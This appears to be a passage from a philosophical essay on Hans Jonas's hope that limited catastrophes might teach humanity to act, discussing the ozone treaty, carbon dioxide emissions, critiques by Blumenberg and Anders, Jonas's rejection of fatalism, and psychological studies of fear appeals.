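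Meiken Endruweit describes a similar contrast in *Verantwortung im Umgang mit dem Fremden* ("Responsibility in Dealing with the Stranger"), a volume edited by Breitling and Seidel (2025). She uses the phrase "Design by Disaster" for a society that introduces technologies and only reacts to their consequences. She thinks it is probably better to act in advance, as Jonas proposed with his heuristics of fear. By that standard, education by catastrophe is second best, and Jonas fell back on it because people had not acted in advance.

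Jonas already had this hope before 1992. On 26 March 1990 the Italian Communist newspaper *l'Unità* printed parts of a conversation between him and the philosopher Vittorio Hösle. They probably spoke before the Berlin Wall fell in November 1989, because Jonas treats the communist East as a lasting power and mentions that people had just celebrated the bicentenary of Kant's *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788). When Hösle asked which political system could best do what was necessary, Jonas had no clear answer. But he said the shock of limited catastrophes might bring the great antagonists together to avoid bigger ones, since environmental damage does not stop at borders.

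### How a disaster could teach people

A disaster can teach people in this way only if it is bad enough to frighten them and small enough for them to recover. They must then connect it with their own behavior. Their fear has to last until a government makes rules in response, and the rules have to work before the damage becomes irreversible.

On 1 November 1986 a warehouse of the chemical company Sandoz burned near Basel, and water from the fire hoses washed tonnes of pesticides into the Rhine. The river turned red, and eels died for about 400 kilometres downstream. The damage was visible and its source was known. Within a year the countries along the Rhine had agreed on a programme to clean it up, and salmon later returned.

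Gradual harm rarely produces such a clear lesson. A gas that builds up in the air for decades does not turn anything red, and when a heatwave comes, people have been through heatwaves before. A driver can blame the weather, other drivers or other countries. Climate scientists can often estimate how much more likely humanity's emissions made the heatwave, but they cannot trace it to any one driver's car.

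People can also learn the wrong lesson from a disaster, or only part of the right one. After the Fukushima reactor accident in March 2011, the German parliament took less than four months to decide to close all the country's nuclear power stations by the end of 2022, though it had extended their operating lives only the autumn before. Germans learned from a disaster in Japan that did not harm them, as Jonas would have wished. But the reactors could have replaced coal power, so fear made parliament act quickly but did not help it judge which danger was greater.

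Catastrophe can educate people only if they also remember its lesson after normal life returns, and societies have often avoided remembering. Drawing on the historian Christian Meier, Nielsen-Sikora connects Jonas's remark to the aftermath of the Second World War. From antiquity until 1918, governments usually ended wars and civil wars by agreeing to forget what had happened, because they feared revenge. In West Germany, public debate about the Nazi past began only in the late 1950s. Jonas, by contrast, treated the catastrophe of his own century as a sign that comparable ones were possible.

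Jonas did not expect disasters to make people morally better. In the conversation with Hösle, he points out that two thousand years of Christian education and the teaching of the Greek philosophers did not prevent Nazism. He refuses to call Nazism a relapse into a more barbaric age, because it arose in a highly scientific one. He sees moral progress only in customs and institutions, such as good courts, welfare systems and international aid, and in the shame people feel when caught violating accepted moral teachings. A disaster might therefore change laws and habits even if people remained as capable of evil as before.

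### The ozone layer and carbon dioxide

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy the ozone high in the atmosphere that protects living things from ultraviolet radiation. In May 1985 British researchers reported that a large part of this ozone was disappearing over Antarctica every spring. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, a few weeks before Jonas's Peace Prize speech, and agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. In 1990 and 1992 they tightened the treaty to make rich countries stop producing them almost entirely by 1996. The United States and the Soviet Union both joined, which is the kind of cooperation between antagonists that Jonas described to Hösle.

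According to the United Nations Environment Programme, countries have since phased out about 99 per cent of the ozone-depleting substances under the treaty. Its 2022 scientific assessment with the World Meteorological Organization projects that the ozone layer will return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. Even after a quick and successful response, recovery takes most of a lifetime because CFCs remain in the air for decades.

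The ozone case shows that fear can lead to effective policy, but it is weaker evidence for education by catastrophe. Scientists discovered the hole with instruments, and hardly anyone had suffered from it. The negotiators in Montreal also relied mainly on forecasts, because researchers were still establishing that CFCs caused the hole. Governments therefore acted largely as Jonas recommended in his heuristics of fear, then went further because of the hole. Their task was also easy by his standards, because only a few companies made CFCs, substitutes soon became available, and nobody had to give up refrigeration. Some of the substitutes were powerful greenhouse gases, so governments agreed in 2016 to reduce those as well.

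Carbon dioxide is a much harder test. In 1992, the year of the title conversation, governments signed the United Nations climate convention in Rio de Janeiro. The average carbon dioxide concentration measured by the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration at Mauna Loa in Hawaii rose from about 356.5 parts per million that year to about 424.6 in 2024. The Global Carbon Project, an international group of scientists, estimates that carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels and cement grew by about two thirds, from about 22.5 billion tonnes in 1992 to about 38 billion in 2025.

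People had disasters to learn from in those years. A heatwave killed tens of thousands of Europeans in 2003. Floods killed more than 180 people in Germany in July 2021, yet the bitter dispute over heating came only two years later. Many Germans had presumably connected the floods with climate change but did not conclude that they should pay for a new heating system.

Timing is the greatest difficulty. Carbon dioxide builds up in the atmosphere like water in a bath with a very slow drain. If all countries halved their emissions tomorrow, the concentration would still rise, only more slowly. Much of the warming would last for centuries even after emissions stopped. By the time a disaster convinced everyone, it might therefore be too late to prevent much of the harm.

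However, there is no date after which action is useless, because every tonne not emitted limits further warming. The European Union's net greenhouse gas emissions in 2023 were more than a third below their 1990 level, which counts against the view that people have learned nothing. The reduction came from laws, industrial change and cheaper technology over three decades, and did not follow any one disaster.

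### Why a successful warning looks false

Jonas valued warnings because people might learn from them without having to suffer real disasters. In a passage from his 1979 book that Fiedler quotes, Jonas calls it the height of injustice to mock alarmists afterwards because things had not turned out so badly, and adds that "their embarrassment may be their merit".

An astronomer's prediction of an eclipse succeeds if the eclipse happens, and nothing her listeners do can affect it. A prophecy of doom is different because it implicitly assumes that people will go on as they are. If they change course, the disaster may not come, but the warning was still correct. In the Bible, Jonah announces that Nineveh will fall in forty days. The people repent and God spares the city, which is the best result a prophet of doom can achieve, but Jonah is angry because he looks like a false prophet.

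Other gloomy forecasts do not depend on what people do. In *L'éthique en temps de catastrophe* ("Ethics in a Time of Catastrophe"), Gillouard (2020) cites one by Yves Cochet, a former French environment minister. In 2019 Cochet called the collapse of globalised society possible from 2020, probable in 2025 and certain around 2030, give or take a few years. If it does not happen, he was simply wrong.

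Hans Blumenberg distrusted the advantage that Jonas gave to prophets of doom. In a text that Fiedler quotes, Blumenberg observes that such prophets can claim to be right whatever happens. They can say that people should have listened if the disaster comes, and take credit for preventing it if it does not, even though nobody can check whether their warnings had any effect.

German forests show why this suspicion is reasonable. In 1981 the soil scientist Bernhard Ulrich warned that the first large forests would die within five years, mainly because of air pollution. In 1983 West Germany ordered power stations to remove sulphur from their smoke, and the forests survived. The warning helped to clean the air, but the five-year forecast was wrong. Operators of older plants had until 1988 to comply, so the new filters can hardly explain why the forests were still standing in 1986.

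Blumenberg was too sweeping, though, in suggesting that nobody can check such warnings. In 2009 NASA researchers simulated an atmosphere in which CFC use had kept growing by 3 per cent a year, and by 2065 it had lost about two thirds of its ozone. Although this was only a simulation, it relied on chemistry that scientists can test separately. People can therefore ask a prophet of doom how the disaster would happen, then check whether the countermeasures interrupted that process. Jonas's defence of alarmists is sound only for those who can explain how the disaster would happen.

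Blumenberg also disagreed with Jonas about the remedy. In a 1970 lecture to German engineers, he argued that only further progress could solve the problems progress had created. He considered relying on something completely different a private moral luxury and a continuation of the belief in miracles in another form. The substitutes for CFCs support his view, since chemists replaced one industrial product with another. But industry had little reason to do this on a large scale until governments, responding to a warning, restricted CFCs.

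### The rejection of fatalism

Jonas wrote at the end of his 1979 book, in a passage that Gillouard quotes, that a prophecy of doom makes sense only if people can still prevent the disaster. He admitted that people are increasingly becoming prisoners of processes they started, but argued that they can learn what was avoidable only by seriously trying to avoid it. Anyone who declares the disaster inevitable before trying claims knowledge that nobody has, and helps bring it about by doing nothing.

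Jonas also asks people to make decisions as if a possible catastrophe were certain, but he doesn't ask them to believe that it is. An engineer who finds a crack in a bridge closes the road as if the bridge were going to fall, and she sends for a repair crew because she thinks the collapse can be prevented.

He kept to this position in his last years. In the conversation with Hösle he remarks that our generation may be the last, and that humanity would not be the first species to die out, but he immediately adds that we must not commit or allow the suicide of the species. The bleakest part of his hope in the title conversation is that it starts from the failure of reason, which is why he turns to terror. Even so, in his other interview of that year he upheld the duty not to give in to fatalism.

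Jonas's best-known statement against fatalism is the title of a two-page text, *Fatalismus wäre Todsünde* ("Fatalism Would Be a Mortal Sin") (Jonas 1994). Dietrich Böhler published it in a volume on the ethics of the future a year after Jonas's death, so the publication date does not show when Jonas first said it. In Christian teaching, a mortal sin is one grave enough to cut a person off from God. By using the term, Jonas treats fatalism as a moral failure as well as a factual error, however bad the forecast is.

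Jonas gave his last speech on 30 January 1993, when he accepted the Nonino Prize near Udine in northern Italy. It was sixty years to the day since Hitler had come to power, and Jonas spoke about racism. He argued that racism had become absurd now that all human beings faced a common danger. Religion had once threatened people with a Last Judgment, he said, and now the tortured planet announced such a day. He called this new revelation "the outcry of mute things" and wanted it to teach people to limit their power together so that they would not all perish. Picht dates his death to 5 February, six days after the speech.

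Jonas's images in Udine are darker than his language in the conversation with Hösle, but his argument is nearly the same. In both, he hopes that a shared danger will unite people who would otherwise be enemies. In the conversation he was thinking of two power blocs. By January 1993 one of them no longer existed, and he appealed to humanity as a whole.

Günther Anders, a philosopher Jonas had known since their student days, reached the conclusion that Jonas rejected. Anders had also studied with Husserl and Heidegger, and was the first husband of Jonas's friend Hannah Arendt. Rasini points out that Anders published many similar ideas about technology in 1956, long before Jonas did. Both men wanted people to use their imagination to grasp what they were doing.

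Jonas and Anders disagreed about whether the future was still open. According to Rasini, Jonas held that the future remains possible until an actual catastrophe ends it, and his ethics is meant to protect that possibility. Anders thought technological activity had already made the future impossible. He thought responsibility could only help people bear this and carry on in the present, and that hope was dangerous because it encouraged them to do nothing. According to Gillouard, Jonas agreed with Anders that technology had escaped the control of its users, but believed humanity could still regain "a power over the power".

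Anders's suspicion of hope applies especially to education by catastrophe, because a person who expects the next disaster to bring everyone to their senses has an excuse to wait for it. Jonas could reply that he based the duty to act on responsibility, so it holds with or without hope. Rasini nevertheless finds an optimistic spirit in Jonas's ethics and attributes it to his religious outlook. Jonas is optimistic compared with Anders, but only in a very limited sense, since he hoped for help from disasters.

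### Whether fear makes people act

In a speech at the World Economic Forum in Davos in 2019, the Swedish climate activist Greta Thunberg took a position close to Jonas's. She told the adults that she did not want their hope but wanted them to panic, to feel the fear she felt every day, and then to act. Rosenberger opens *Banges Hoffen* ("Anxious Hoping") with this speech and takes her to mean that only fear leads to decisive action.

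Gillouard thinks Jonas has a problem because people have to deliberately make themselves fear for future generations. This fear can lead to what Jonas calls anticipatory remorse, a feeling of guilt toward people we are about to harm. But only people who already accept a duty to future generations will make the effort to produce the fear. The prospect of catastrophe therefore strengthens their commitment but does little to win over anyone else. A real disaster could reach the others, which may be why Jonas placed some hope in it.

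Gillouard concludes that people who recognise a duty to act are moved by a catastrophe when they regard it as inevitable and already under way, while its final outcome remains uncertain. His example is the philosopher Simone Weil, who in 1934 predicted the collapse of modern civilisation and worked against oppression until her death. Benedikte Zitouni and François Thoreau, whom he quotes, argue instead that a catastrophe people cannot avert makes them cynical. Weil's example shows that despair about the outcome need not paralyse a person, but she was exceptional, and a policy has to work with ordinary people.

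In a chapter that first appeared in 2018, included in Breitling and Seidel's volume, Christian Thies says he thinks Jonas remained attached to pessimism in two ways, by giving priority to the bad forecast and by rejecting every utopia. Many readers took the first to mean that any imaginable bad outcome, not only a threat to humanity's existence, should stop a project. Thies says this would paralyse action completely. He also thinks utopian ideas are useful because they motivate people, as Kant's idea of perpetual peace did. He recommends the attitude of cathedral builders, who worked on something they would not live to see finished, but adds that we do not have the six centuries Cologne Cathedral took.

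Psychologists have tested part of this dispute. In 2015 Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined the results of 127 articles on frightening messages and found that, on average, the messages changed attitudes, intentions and behaviour. They worked better when they also described what people could do, and when they recommended a single action rather than a repeated one. The last result counts against Jonas, whose main worry was everyday habits such as driving.

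In 2024 Madalina Vlasceanu, Kimberly Doell and colleagues published an experiment on climate change with more than 59,000 people in 63 countries. Negative emotions made participants most willing to share information on social media, but none of the eleven methods tested increased the effort they put into a tedious task that funded tree planting. Support for climate policy rose most, by 2.6 per cent, among those who wrote a letter to a member of a future generation. Jonas similarly demanded that people imagine those who will live with the consequences. The effect was small, but the exercise was short, and we can infer little from the result about how people respond to a flood in their own town.
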